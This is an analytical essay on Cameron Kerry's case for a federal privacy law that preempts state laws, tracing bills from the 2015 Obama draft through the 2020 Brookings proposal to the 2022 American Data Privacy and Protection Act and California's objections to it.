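# Cameron Kerry on federal preemption of state privacy and AI laws

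## Federal preemption and Kerry's early case for a national privacy law, to 2019

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. He has pressed for a national privacy law since his time in the Obama administration. He thinks such a law should override many state privacy laws, including much of California's, as long as it protects people well in return. The United States has no general federal privacy law. It has separate statutes for health records, credit reports, children's data and a few other subjects, and states have been passing general privacy laws since 2018. Whether a federal law should override those state laws is one of the two questions that have most delayed a federal bill. The same question has since come up over state laws on AI.

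### How federal law overrides state law

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Its basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for lawmakers, Congress can preempt state laws expressly, through a clause specifying which ones give way, or by implication, when a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. The main privacy bills contain express clauses, so most of the dispute is over their wording.

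Suppose Congress passes a law that lets people opt out of the sale of their location data. One state already has a stricter law that requires companies to get permission before selling this data. The state also has an older law that forbids companies to sell library borrowing records, which the federal law doesn't cover.

If the federal act is a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, both state laws survive. An app company has to ask permission in that state and can wait for people to opt out everywhere else. If the act is a ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed, the permission rule falls and the company can offer the same opt-out nationwide. The library law survives, because Congress set no standard for library records. Under field preemption, Congress takes over the whole subject, whether or not a given state law conflicts with the federal rules. If the subject is "data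 privacy", the library law goes too, and nothing federal replaces it. (Strictly, lawyers use "field preemption" for something courts infer, as they have with nuclear safety. In the privacy debate people also use it for an express clause of that breadth.)

Congress can soften any of these methods with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force. In practice, it has mixed the methods freely. *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, surveys twelve federal privacy statutes passed between 1968 and 2003 and concludes that "floor or ceiling" is too crude a description. For example, the law on commercial email displaces a great deal of state law, while the law on telemarketing calls displaces little. The paper suggests a practical reason for the difference. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, but a home phone number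 did in 1991, when Congress wrote the telemarketing law, so telemarketers could follow each state's rules without much trouble. Much of what websites collect looks more like the email case, which is a fair argument for uniform national rules. That argument hardly applies to companies that sell location data, since they know where people are.

### From the 2012 blueprint to the 2015 draft bill

Kerry came to the question as a government lawyer. He was general counsel of the Commerce Department and then its acting secretary, according to his profile at Brookings, *Cameron F. Kerry*. He led the task force that developed the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the White House issued in 2012, and then drafted legislation to put it into law. (The similarly named Kerry-McCain bill of 2011, which the advertising technology company MediaMath later recommended to Congress as a guide, was his brother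 John's, then a senator.)

The bill of rights set out seven principles for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to enforce. Two of them recur throughout Kerry's later writing. "Respect for context" meant companies should use data in ways that fit the circumstances in which people provided it. "Focused collection" meant they should collect only what their purposes required, an early version of what privacy lawyers now call data minimization.

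In its 2012 blueprint, the administration asked Congress to preempt state laws "inconsistent" with the bill of rights, partly because it wanted companies to sign up to enforceable codes of conduct and expected few to do so if states could then pass stricter rules. Kerry would use the word "inconsistent" again in his own 2020 proposal.

The bill that the administration published in February 2015 went further. The Obama administration's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015) would have preempted any state provision that "imposes requirements on covered entities with respect to personal data processing". That wording contains no test of inconsistency, so a state law could match the federal one exactly and still fall. A fairly long savings clause then spared state laws on:

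- health and financial information
- notice of data breaches
- the privacy of minors and school students
- contract, tort and trespass
- fraud and public safety

State officials could also still enforce general consumer protection law. Library records are not on the list, so the library law in the earlier example would have been preempted.

Under the draft, a state attorney general could sue only in federal court and, unless the FTC took up the case, could win only an order to stop the violation. The draft also ruled out a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations themselves. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) called the draft "deeply disappointing" and objected, among other things, that it would preempt stronger state laws.

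It is hard to know how much of that preemption clause came from Kerry. In *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* (2018), he wrote that he had drafted legislation but that the proposal came out after he left the government, and that it "did not get much traction". He had been at Brookings since December 2013. The 2015 text is therefore better evidence of the administration's final position than of Kerry's own view of state law.

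In a 2022 interview with The Markup, a technology news site, Kerry recalled seeking support on Capitol Hill ten years earlier and finding none, even among people who had since put their names on privacy bills. His team had discussed a private right of action but dropped the idea because proposing one would have lost them what business support they had.

### What California changed

That support was weak partly because no state had a general privacy law for companies to escape. California passed the first, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in June 2018, under pressure from a privacy measure planned for the November ballot. The measure's lead sponsor had agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed and the governor signed a milder bill by a fixed deadline. In an editorial on the day of the deadline, the Los Angeles Times (2018) backed the bill but noted that the main thing consumers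 gave up was the ballot measure's right to sue companies that misuse data. The bill left those lawsuits to the state attorney general, and the CCPA let individuals sue only over data breaches.

The act took effect in January 2020. It gave Californians the right to learn what information a business collects about them and whether the business shares or sells it. They could also obtain the data, take it to another provider, have it deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. In November 2020 voters strengthened the law with a second ballot measure. It added a right to correct data and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the country's first such agency, with guaranteed funding of $10 million a year. The measure also barred the legislature from weakening the law's protections, which matters for preemption because it left Congress as one of the few bodies that could still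 do so.

Two weeks after the CCPA passed, Kerry wrote that California's broad new act, added to state laws on drones, license plate readers, educational software and much else, made a single set of federal rules look attractive to businesses. Multinational companies had also just spent two years preparing for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a comprehensive American law looked less daunting. Before 2018 a company could oppose a federal bill and expect to be left mostly alone, but afterwards the likely alternative to a federal law was a different law in each state.

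The CCPA gave members of Congress a reason to act and a text to borrow from, but it also meant that a preemptive bill would now take privacy protections away from voters. "California's law is best," said Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, "why would we want to preempt it?" By April 2019 senators were already divided over preemption. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Privacy Legislation Introduced, but Future Unclear* (2019) reports that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected that draft proposals often undercut existing state protections, while the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis spoke in favor of preemption.

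Advocacy groups also firmly opposed preemption. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Preemption of State Laws* (2019), a coalition of consumer and privacy organizations called the complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws specious and argued that preempting the stronger ones would benefit only technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a better argument in *Consumer Privacy Legislation* (2019), which was that states had been the ones passing privacy laws. Illinois passed a law on biometric data such as fingerprints in 2008, and Vermont began regulating data brokers in 2018, the same year as the CCPA. If Congress had set a ceiling on privacy law in, say, 2007, it could have stopped all three.

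In 2018, Kerry acknowledged that preemption would mean giving up "some strong state laws and remedies" in exchange for consistent federal rules. He wrote that this trade would be difficult and could work only if the federal baseline was strong enough.

### The 2019 op-ed

The next year, he made the case to Californians in the Los Angeles Times. *A federal privacy law could do better than California's* ran a few months before the CCPA took effect, and Brookings reposted it.

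Kerry objected that the CCPA relies on individuals to protect themselves. Californians have to work out which businesses hold their data and tell each one to stop selling it. In his 2018 paper, he had already called informed consent "a fantasy today" because people don't read privacy policies and nobody asks passers-by to agree to a street camera. In the op-ed, he quoted Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who had told a Senate hearing that laws based on notice and consent, including the CCPA, put "an untenable burden on consumers".

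Kerry wanted Congress to put the burden on businesses by limiting what data they may collect and regulating how they use it. For example, a flashlight app that records its users' locations could keep doing so if users only had a right to opt out of the sale of their data. A limit on collection would stop the recording because the app doesn't need locations to work, and it would protect even users who never opened the settings menu.

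He thought Californians would lose little in exchange. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, both major business lobbies, supported rights to see, correct, delete and move one's data, so any federal law would probably include them. He wrongly listed correction among the rights the CCPA already gave; California added it through the 2020 ballot measure. But he called a right to sue "something Congress is unlikely to adopt", and pointed out that California's version covered only data breaches anyway. He relied instead on the FTC and the state attorneys general, who he said would together give the country "the strongest privacy enforcement regime in the world". He offered no figures on staff or budgets to support that claim.

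The op-ed makes a good case that Congress could write a better law than the CCPA, but it does less to show that this law has to replace the CCPA. Congress could limit collection nationwide and let California keep its own act, which is roughly what the advocacy groups wanted. Kerry had two answers. He argued for consistency, noting that the European Union had adopted the GDPR both to raise privacy standards and to make them the same in every member state. He also made a political argument that companies were coming out in support of federal rules, "so long as those would preempt the CCPA". The political argument is stronger, but it justifies accepting preemption only if the federal law is strong.

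### The Wicker and Cantwell texts

Before legislative text appeared in November 2019, Senate Democratic leaders released a set of principles, prefaced by a statement that nothing in them should "change or displace existing privacy laws". In *Senate Democratic privacy principles*, Kerry described preemption and the private right of action as "endgame issues" that negotiators could not settle until they knew how strong the rest of the bill would be. The two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee then produced rival texts within days of each other.

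Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman, circulated a draft that barred states from keeping any law "related to the data privacy or security and associated activities of covered entities". Bloomberg Law's *Federal Privacy Law Would Override States Under Draft Plan* (2019) noted that the only exception was for rules on notifying people of data breaches. This was express field preemption, and it was much broader than the 2015 draft, which listed exemptions.

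Peter Swire and Polly Sanderson showed how far such wording might reach in *Federal privacy preemption and informed consideration of existing and future state laws* (2020). They went through a standard compilation of state privacy laws and listed 21 kinds that relate to the commercial use of personal information. The list included limits on disclosing bank records, protections for HIV test results, bans on employers demanding social media passwords, and prohibitions on selling library records. It also included attorney-client privilege, which they doubted the drafters meant to repeal.

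Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, took nearly the opposite approach. Her Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act set a floor for privacy protection. It overrode only "directly conflicting" state laws and specified that a state law does not directly conflict if it gives people more protection. It also preserved eight categories of state law by name. In the location-data example, Cantwell's bill would preserve both of the state's laws, while Wicker's draft would override them.

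The two texts differed just as much on lawsuits. Cantwell's bill let individuals sue for damages and court orders, while Wicker's draft did not, although Hunton Privacy Blog's *Senator Wicker Circulates Draft Privacy Bill* (2019) reported that he would consider a sufficiently narrow right to sue.

The parties were surprisingly close, however, on the limits Kerry cared most about. *Game on* (2019), his comparison of the texts, found that both would restrict the collection, use and retention of data to what was "reasonably necessary, proportionate, and limited" for defined purposes. Wicker's list of purposes was looser, since it included improving products. Kerry still judged that either text would protect people better than the CCPA did, which gave the op-ed some support, at least on paper.

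He had also become less sure that a right to sue was hopeless. He reported that some businesses had begun to consider what remedies they could accept in return for meaningful preemption. He called Wicker's preemption clause "sweeping" and placed Cantwell's "somewhat nearer the middle", though he thought hers left companies widely exposed to stronger state laws. He wrote that a national standard did not require "effacing a body of state privacy laws" that went back to 1890. He believed a compromise clause was possible but did not yet offer one. Cantwell formally introduced her bill on December 3 with four sponsors, all Democrats, and according to LegiScan's *Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act* (2019) it died in committee.

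## The 2020 proposal to replace competing state privacy laws and keep others

When Kerry called preemption an "endgame issue", he was using a classification he had worked out during months of talks with companies, trade groups and advocates. He sorted the parts of a privacy bill by how much people disagreed about them and how hard the disagreement was to resolve. Brookings' *Protecting Information Privacy* (2019), the transcript of a September event, has him describing four groups, which he later named as follows:

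- **Implementation issues:** the rights to see, correct, delete and move one's data, along with notice. Nearly every proposal had some version of these.
- **Solvable issues:** which information a law covers, what powers the FTC gets, what state attorneys general can do. People agreed in general but cared a lot about the wording.
- **Hard issues:** limits on collecting, using and sharing data, and discrimination by algorithms. These are complicated, and they affect how companies make money.
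- **Endgame issues:** preemption and the private right of action.

Preemption is in the last group even though it isn't especially complicated. Kerry (2026) explained in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation* that existing laws offer plenty of templates for endgame issues, so settling them depends on political choices once the other issues are mostly resolved. At the 2019 event, Kerry agreed with Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, that preemption could be acceptable in return for a very strong bill. Sally Greenberg of the National Consumers League, who was on the same panel, called preemption "a hard pill to swallow" for many consumer groups.

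By June 2020 Kerry thought the endgame could begin, since the Wicker and Cantwell texts had turned out to be fairly close on everything else. *Bridging the gaps* (Kerry, Morris and colleagues, 2020) therefore put the endgame issues first, and was published with a model bill, the *Information Privacy Act* (2020). Two weeks later, Kerry and John Morris, another former Commerce Department official, explained the preemption part in an article. Kerry has since described the report as a "grand bargain" that trades significant preemption of state privacy laws for strong federal protections and some redress for individuals.

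### The case for one national rule

Kerry and Morris (2020), in *Preemption*, compared online services to railroads and cars, which mostly follow federal standards, rather than to insurance, which states mostly regulate. They didn't develop the comparison, and it is weaker than it looks. Insurers also sell nationwide, and they manage with a regulator in every state. Cars are an awkward example too, because the Clean Air Act has long let California seek permission to set stricter emission limits than federal law does.

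Kerry and Morris have better evidence on speed. Even basic laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches took more than 15 years to pass in all 50 states, and Kerry and Morris expected broader privacy laws to spread at least as unevenly. A privacy bill had just failed in Washington State, where Democrats controlled the house, because business and advocacy groups couldn't agree on private lawsuits. But every state did eventually pass a breach notice law, while Congress never passed a general one, so this history doesn't show that waiting for Congress is faster.

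That leaves the political argument, which Kerry had already made in 2019 and now put more bluntly: "significant preemption is the price to pay" for strong national protections. In private roundtables, he and Morris had found that preemption was the "paramount goal" for corporations and that public interest advocates recognized this. They also warned companies that holding out for sweeping preemption with no individual remedies would make a national standard harder to get. (Brookings disclosed in the report that Apple, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Verizon give it financial support, and stated that no donation influenced the findings.)

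### How the formula works

Kerry and his co-authors rewrote Cantwell's preemption clause and expanded her savings clause. The savings clause preserves general consumer protection and civil rights laws, breach notification laws, and laws on the privacy of employees, students and library users. It also preserves contract, property and tort law, criminal laws on fraud and theft, and laws on Social Security numbers, vehicle licenses and public records. They added state constitutions, which matters in California, whose constitution expressly protects privacy. They meant the clause to save the library law that the 2015 draft would have preempted.

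The preemption clause would override state laws on collecting, processing, transferring and securing personal data "to the extent such law is inconsistent" with the federal act. Under that wording, a court should remove only the inconsistent part of a state law. Kerry and Morris borrowed the test from the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, which also placed federal rules on top of existing state regulation. (They cited section 536 of the relevant title of the US Code, but the clause is in section 556.) They also deleted Cantwell's exception for more protective state laws, so a state law could be preempted for being stricter.

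The FTC could settle disputes over state laws itself, on its own initiative or in response to a petition, to avoid a lawsuit over each one. It could override a state law that "directly conflicts" with the federal act, but only as far as "necessary to prevent such conflict". It could also act when two states' laws conflict with each other and burden interstate commerce.

States would keep a large role in enforcement. Under the model bill, a state attorney general could sue in federal court for damages, civil penalties, and an order to stop the violation, far more than the 2015 draft allowed. The FTC could take over the case, though Kerry and his colleagues expected it to do so rarely. They also proposed at least 500 new privacy staff for the FTC, noting that Britain's regulator had over 500 employees for a population one-fifth the size of America's.

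The last part is a partial sunset. Swire and Sanderson had suggested in January 2020 that a sunset could prompt Congress to reexamine preemption as technology changed. Under the Brookings version, a stronger state law could stand if it met three conditions:

1. The state enacts it at least eight years after Congress enacts the federal law.
2. Its text states explicitly that it supplements the federal law.
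3. It gives people greater protection than the federal law does.

The federal law would then become a floor for new state laws. State laws it had already replaced wouldn't take effect again automatically, so California would have to reenact any part of the CCPA that had been replaced.

### Three state laws under the formula

If Congress passed the model bill, an existing state law requiring companies to tell customers within 30 days when hackers steal their data would survive. It is on the bill's list of state laws to preserve, and the bill has no rule on breach notices for it to contradict. If the same law also specified how companies must encrypt customer files, that part would be less likely to survive, because the bill has its own data security standard.

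In year three, the state forbids retailers to share a customer's purchase history without asking first. The federal act lets them share ordinary data until the customer opts out. It requires permission only for "sensitive" data, such as health information or precise location, which excludes most purchases. Kerry's formula is meant to override the state rule. A retailer could ask a court or the FTC to confirm this, and the rest of the state's law would stay in force. Waiting for the sunset wouldn't help the state, because the first condition depends on when the state enacted the rule. A rule passed in year three still fails that condition in year nine.

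So in year nine the legislature passes the rule again, this time stating that it supplements the federal law. The rule now meets all three conditions, and retailers have to ask permission in that state while offering an opt-out elsewhere. If another state later passed a conflicting rule that made interstate business harder, the FTC could still override either rule.

### The right to sue

In exchange for preemption, advocates would get a right for individuals to sue. Kerry had written in the 2019 op-ed that Congress was unlikely to adopt such a right, but by 2020 he and his co-authors thought a federal bill was unlikely to pass without some form of it. Gray and Sanderson describe the disagreement in *Endgame Issues*, a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum. Advocates fear that a federal agency won't have the resources or the will to pursue violations that harm only a few people. Business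 groups reply that privacy harms are hard to measure and that class actions reward lawyers for bringing weak cases.

The Brookings answer was to make some violations much easier to sue over than others:

| What the company did | What the person has to show |
|---|---|
| Caused a harm such as financial loss, a highly offensive intrusion or illegal discrimination | The company could reasonably have foreseen the harm |
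| Broke a main privacy rule, such as those on consent, data security or limits on data use | "Knowing or reckless" disregard for people's privacy or security |
| Broke an administrative rule, such as the duty to answer deletion requests or appoint a privacy officer | A "willful or repeated" violation |

Plaintiffs who won would usually recover only their actual losses, plus legal fees. For willful or repeated violations, a court could add $100 to $1,000 per violation per day. A single mistake wouldn't count as "repeated" just because it affected a million customers. The authors had in mind a 2019 verdict against the marketing company ViSalus under the federal robocall law, in which a fixed sum per violation, multiplied across a large class, came to $925 million.

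Before suing, a person would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. Say a fitness app passes a customer's health data to an advertiser without permission. The customer first complains under the bill's "right to recourse", and the company has 45 days to respond and can offer money. A customer who isn't satisfied can then sue, attaching a sworn statement about what happened. A customer who turns down an offer and wins no more than that in court would have to pay costs. Smaller companies would be exempt from the recourse process, so their customers would send a written demand and wait 30 days instead. Someone in immediate danger, such as from a stalker, could skip the wait.

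The model bill favors plaintiffs in one important way by voiding contract terms, agreed to before a dispute arises, that force customers into private arbitration or stop them from joining class actions. Without that rule, companies could use their terms of service to avoid much of the new right to sue.

But the bargain would also take away existing rights. The federal lawsuit would be the "exclusive" remedy for the injury at issue, and the proposal drops Cantwell's protection for state laws that let people sue. Illinois residents would most obviously lose, because their state's biometric privacy law lets people collect fixed damages even for careless violations, while the Brookings plan would require proof of knowing or reckless conduct for a comparable failure to get consent. An exclusive federal remedy is also hard to reconcile with a savings clause that preserves state tort claims for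 "invasion of privacy". People in states with no general privacy law, though, would clearly gain from the proposal.

### What counts as "inconsistent"

The formula depends heavily on the word "inconsistent," which has at least two plausible meanings. A state law could be inconsistent with federal law because a company can't obey both, or because the two set different standards, even if a company could obey both by following the stricter one. The purchase-history rule is inconsistent only in the second sense, since a retailer can comply with both laws by asking permission and also honoring opt-outs.

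Kerry and his co-authors clearly wanted the second meaning. They recommended preempting inconsistent laws "that 'afford a greater level of protection'" than the federal one, but the main preemption clause of the *Information Privacy Act* doesn't mention stricter laws. A judge could infer from the sunset that the act preempts them, because there would be little point in readmitting stronger state laws after eight years if the act had never displaced them. Saying so in the clause would have been safer.

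The problem gets harder with small companies. The model bill exempts some businesses from the duty to delete data on request. To qualify, a business must have modest revenue, handle data on no more than 100,000 people, and not make most of its money by transferring that data. In 2020 the CCPA applied to businesses that handled data on as few as 50,000 people. Suppose a California company holds data on 70,000 people and otherwise qualifies for the federal exemption. The state's deletion right could be filling a gap in the federal law, which the bill was meant to allow, or contradicting a deliberate exemption. Either reading is reasonable, and the company would need to know which was correct before deciding whether to build a deletion system.

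Kerry and Morris admitted that the boundaries would be "indefinite" and that courts might have to define them case by case. They were reassured by cable television, where "in our experience" most preemption disputes had ended in accommodation, but they gave no examples. Cable is also an unusually favorable case, because a cable company negotiates its franchise with a local authority and expects to deal with it for years, so both have reasons to compromise. A privacy law would cover much of the economy, and most companies have no such relationship with the states whose laws they would be challenging. The Cable Act's own privacy section doesn't help much either, since it permits state privacy laws "consistent with" it and leaves open which laws those are.

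The FTC might not be able to clear this up. Kerry and his coauthors rejected Cantwell's "directly conflicting" test partly because people would argue over whether a conflict was direct, yet their proposal would give the FTC power over state laws that "directly" conflict with the federal act. A company challenging the purchase-history rule might therefore lose at the FTC under this narrow test even if it would win in court under the broad one.

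The savings clause has a similar flaw. In the model bill, it applies "except to the extent specifically provided" in the preemption clause. A company could therefore argue that the federal act preempts even a listed law, such as the one on library records, if the two are inconsistent. That would defeat much of the purpose of the list. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and they could have fixed it by making the savings clause override the preemption clause.

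The proposal's timing also creates a problem. Kerry and colleagues wanted preemption to start on the day the law passed, but most duties on companies would start 180 days later, and the federal rights to see, correct, delete and move data only after two years. A company could argue that Californians had immediately lost their right to delete data and would have to wait two years for the replacement. Delaying preemption of each state right until its federal equivalent took effect would solve this with little downside for anyone. The report and the model bill also differ on when private lawsuits could begin. The report recommends a two-year wait after the law takes effect, while the model bill sets one year after the relevant duty does.

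### Whether the sunset would last

Kerry and Morris wrote that they had drawn the "concept, text, and duration" of the sunset from the 1996 amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports. The concept and text do match, with the same three conditions in nearly the same words, but the duration was a little over seven years rather than the proposal's eight. Congress enacted the amendments on September 30, 1996 and allowed stronger state laws enacted after January 1, 2004.

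More importantly, the states never benefited from that date. Congress removed the sunset through the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which President George W. Bush signed on December 4, 2003, four weeks before states could have started using it, so preemption that was supposed to be temporary became permanent. Kerry and Morris told readers that industry had lobbied to eliminate the 1996 sunset, and they predicted that it would do the same with theirs. They didn't mention that the lobbying had worked, which seems like what an advocate considering this bargain would most want to know.

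They had two purposes for the sunset, and the precedent is different for each. One was to make Congress revisit the law, with companies asking to keep preemption and advocates asking for improvements. This happened in 2003, when the act that ended the sunset also gave Americans a free annual credit report from each national credit bureau and new protections against identity theft. The deadline probably helped, because companies needed a new law and consumer groups could ask for something in return.

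The sunset was also meant as a "safety valve" that would let states respond to new problems if Congress did nothing. The 1996 sunset never took effect, but a privacy sunset might be more likely to, since Congress has found it much harder to legislate on privacy than on credit reporting, and a deadlocked Congress would let the limit on state laws expire. Still, no Congress can stop a later one from repealing a sunset, and companies that had spent eight years building their systems around a single national rule would have good reason to ask for a repeal. Advocates could reasonably have expected the Brookings sunset to give them a second negotiation with some leverage, but they couldn't have counted on it to return power to the states.

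## The 2022 federal bill and California's objections

Two years later, Congress came close to passing a compromise much like Kerry's proposal, but without the sunset. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have limited companies' data collection and let individuals sue over some violations. In exchange, it would have overridden most of California's privacy law and similar laws in four other states.

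Kerry's *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?* (2024) traces the bill to a private agreement between Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn, who had disagreed about preemption in 2019. They never published their text, but it showed that the parties could compromise, and the leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees began to negotiate. Three of the four leaders agreed on a bill: Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair of the House committee; Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican; and Wicker. Cantwell, by then chair of the Senate committee, did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) quotes her complaint about "major enforcement holes". Pallone introduced the bill on June 21, 2022, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an amended version on July 20 by 53 votes to 2.

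### What the bill would have preempted

The committee's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act" or by federal rules issued under it. A state law could therefore be preempted even if it was stricter than the federal one and companies could easily obey both. Kerry argued that this still stopped well short of field preemption. The Supreme Court has interpreted similar wording as displacing a state law only where federal rules "substantially subsume" its subject, so states can add to federal provisions that set only general terms.

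A court would look for a federal provision on the same subject. In the earlier example, a state forbids retailers to share purchase histories without asking. The ADPPA would preempt that rule because it let people opt out of transfers of ordinary data. It would also preempt a state law requiring permission to sell location data, but people there would lose little, because the ADPPA itself required consent before a company transferred sensitive data such as location.

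Automated decisions are a harder case. California's law directs its privacy agency to write rules letting people opt out of them. The ADPPA had no such right, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, concluded that California's right would survive. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), the group behind the state's ballot measures, reprinted a chart containing that conclusion and added its own rebuttals. A company could argue that the ADPPA's rules on algorithms already covered the subject.

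The savings clause had 19 entries, many of which match Kerry's 2020 list, including general consumer protection and civil rights laws, breach notification laws, and laws on employee, student and library records. The committee added laws on facial recognition, electronic surveillance and medical information. It also named two Illinois privacy laws and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, so Illinois residents could still have brought the biometric lawsuits that the Brookings plan would have curtailed.

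Another subsection goes further, perhaps by accident, and preserves "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief". Read literally, this would let a state protect almost any privacy rule from preemption by attaching a right to sue. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make it unnecessary to list the Illinois and California lawsuits by name.

| | Brookings proposal, 2020 | ADPPA, 2022 |
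|---|---|---|
| State laws that fall | Those "inconsistent" with the act | Those "covered by" the act |
| State laws that survive | A list, including state constitutions | A longer list, without state constitutions |
| Who settles disputes | The courts or the FTC | The courts |
| Sunset | Stronger state laws allowed after eight years | None |
| Private lawsuits | Proof of fault varies with the violation | No added proof of fault, but only for listed provisions |
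| Arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute | Void | Void for minors, and for claims of physical harm or gender or partner-based violence |

The ADPPA shared the basic trade in Kerry's formula, along with the long savings clause and enforcement by state attorneys general. It lacked his two provisions for correcting mistakes, FTC rulings and a sunset. Companies and states would therefore have had to litigate the meaning of "covered by" one law at a time, and only Congress could have loosened the limit on states.

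The bill partly fixed the timing problem in the Brookings plan. The whole act, including preemption, would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, so states wouldn't have lost their laws immediately. Private lawsuits would have begun two years after that. When The Markup asked about a two-year gap in enforcement, even in California, Kerry agreed there would be one "in some important respects" but thought the wait was reasonable.

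### Kerry's comparison with the CCPA

Kerry defended the ADPPA in Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, written in late 2022. As in 2019, he cared most about limits on collection. The bill would have confined companies to data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a product the customer requested, or to one of 17 permitted purposes. California's law uses similar words but measures necessity against purposes the company chooses, which Kerry called circular. On his reading, the maker of a flashlight app could announce in California that it collects location data for marketing, and the data would be necessary for that purpose. Under the ADPPA, the company would have to connect the data to the flashlight or to one of the permitted purposes.

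Californians for Consumer Privacy rated the two laws roughly equal here, because the list of permitted purposes included targeted advertising. Kerry replied that advertisers could use only data that a company had already collected for another permitted purpose, and that people could opt out. He didn't answer the group's other complaint, that the list also included improving a product. The group warned that Instagram could share data with other companies and call it an improvement, and the wording does seem loose enough for a company to try. California was also tightening its own standard. In October 2022, its agency published draft rules limiting collection to what consumers would reasonably expect, though Kerry noted that someone might challenge the agency's authority to issue them.

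For sensitive data, such as health records, the ADPPA generally allowed only uses "strictly necessary" to provide the service or serve listed purposes, and it required consent before most sharing with third parties. Californians have to opt out instead, the kind of burden Kerry had criticized in 2019. But California counts sexual orientation as sensitive data, and the federal bill didn't.

The bill also banned using personal data to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, even unintentionally. The CCPA has no such rule. California's Unruh Act, a general civil rights law, covers only intentional discrimination by businesses, and in August 2022 a state appeals court cast doubt on whether it applies to websites at all. The ADPPA preserved state civil rights laws, so Californians would have kept any protections they had under the Unruh Act.

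The ADPPA clearly gave people a broader right to sue than the CCPA does, though the difference is smaller than Kerry's summary suggests. People could have sued for actual losses over misuse of sensitive data, discrimination, poor security and several other violations, while the CCPA allows suits only over data breaches. But only the FTC and state officials could have enforced the bill's general limit on collecting data, the part Kerry valued most. Companies could also have kept most arbitration clauses in their contracts with adults, which would have prevented many of the permitted claims from reaching court.

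Kerry also cited a chart from EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law that compared the ADPPA with California's law. By his count, the ADPPA was rated stronger on 14 of 25 aspects, California's law was rated stronger on two, and the two were roughly equal on nine. The tally gives every aspect equal weight, but one of the two that favored California was the rule that its legislature can't weaken the law, which Californians for Consumer Privacy called the most important distinction in the debate. Fitzgerald and Butler (2022) answered this objection well for EPIC in *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. They argued that a later Congress could preempt California with a weaker law anyway, so defeating the ADPPA wouldn't make California's protections permanent.

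Better evidence for Kerry comes from people who disagreed with him about preemption. EPIC and the privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove all preferred a federal floor that states could exceed. But EPIC agreed with him that the ADPPA was the stronger law, and Kerry reported that Citron and Solove did too.

Kerry conceded that California's law might adapt better to new technology, because much of it works through rules that the state agency writes, while the ADPPA let the FTC write rules only on particular subjects. He suggested giving the FTC more "focused and concrete" rulemaking to accommodate California without reopening the deal on preemption.

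### The case for a floor

The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency voted unanimously on July 28 to oppose the ADPPA and any other bill that preempted the CCPA, but it supported a federal "true floor". The agency's director, Ashkan Soltani, then wrote to Pelosi. In the agency's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), he called the bill a "false choice" because Congress could give everyone federal rights and still let states improve on them.

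The opponents' best argument concerned future state laws. Even if the ADPPA was stronger than the CCPA in 2022, technology would change, and Congress had never passed a general privacy law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to this "freeze" on state law. Soltani told The Markup that the bill would "lock into amber" its protections, and he called it a trap.

Ten state attorneys general (2022) gave examples of state privacy and security laws, some of which the ADPPA's savings clause would have protected better than others. California had sued Glow, the maker of a fertility-tracking app, under a state medical privacy law because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, didn't apply to the app. The ADPPA would have preserved that state law. It would also have let states keep updating their breach notification laws, as several had done after companies began using biometric data to verify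 customers' identities. But state data security rules would have been at real risk of preemption, because the ADPPA had its own section on data security. Massachusetts had sued the credit bureau Equifax under such rules, and California had passed a security law for internet-connected devices after a rise in malware attacks.

Kerry's proposal for more federal rulemaking only partly meets this objection, since it depends on the FTC using that power. The sunset clause he proposed in 2020 was meant for cases where federal bodies do nothing, but he didn't suggest adding one to the ADPPA.

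The attorneys general also objected that the bill barred states from citing a violation of the federal act in a state consumer protection case, an objection his article didn't address. Many attorneys general use their consumer protection powers to demand documents, so the bar could prevent an investigation from starting. The committee's text protects their investigative powers only from the section on state enforcement, and the bar is in a different section, though one more sentence in the bill would probably have fixed this.

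The California agency worried about its own future too. The ADPPA authorized it to enforce the federal act "in the same manner" as the CCPA (although the clause gives the wrong section number for the CCPA). Soltani saw "significant uncertainties", and his staff thought California might first have to pass a law authorizing the agency to do so. Kerry replied that the text was explicit, and asked whether the source of the law mattered if people's rights were equivalent or stronger. He has the better argument on enforcement, since California could have removed the doubt with a short law. But he accepted that the agency would lose its power to write rules on subjects the federal act would preempt, even though he had just credited those rules with making California's law adaptable.

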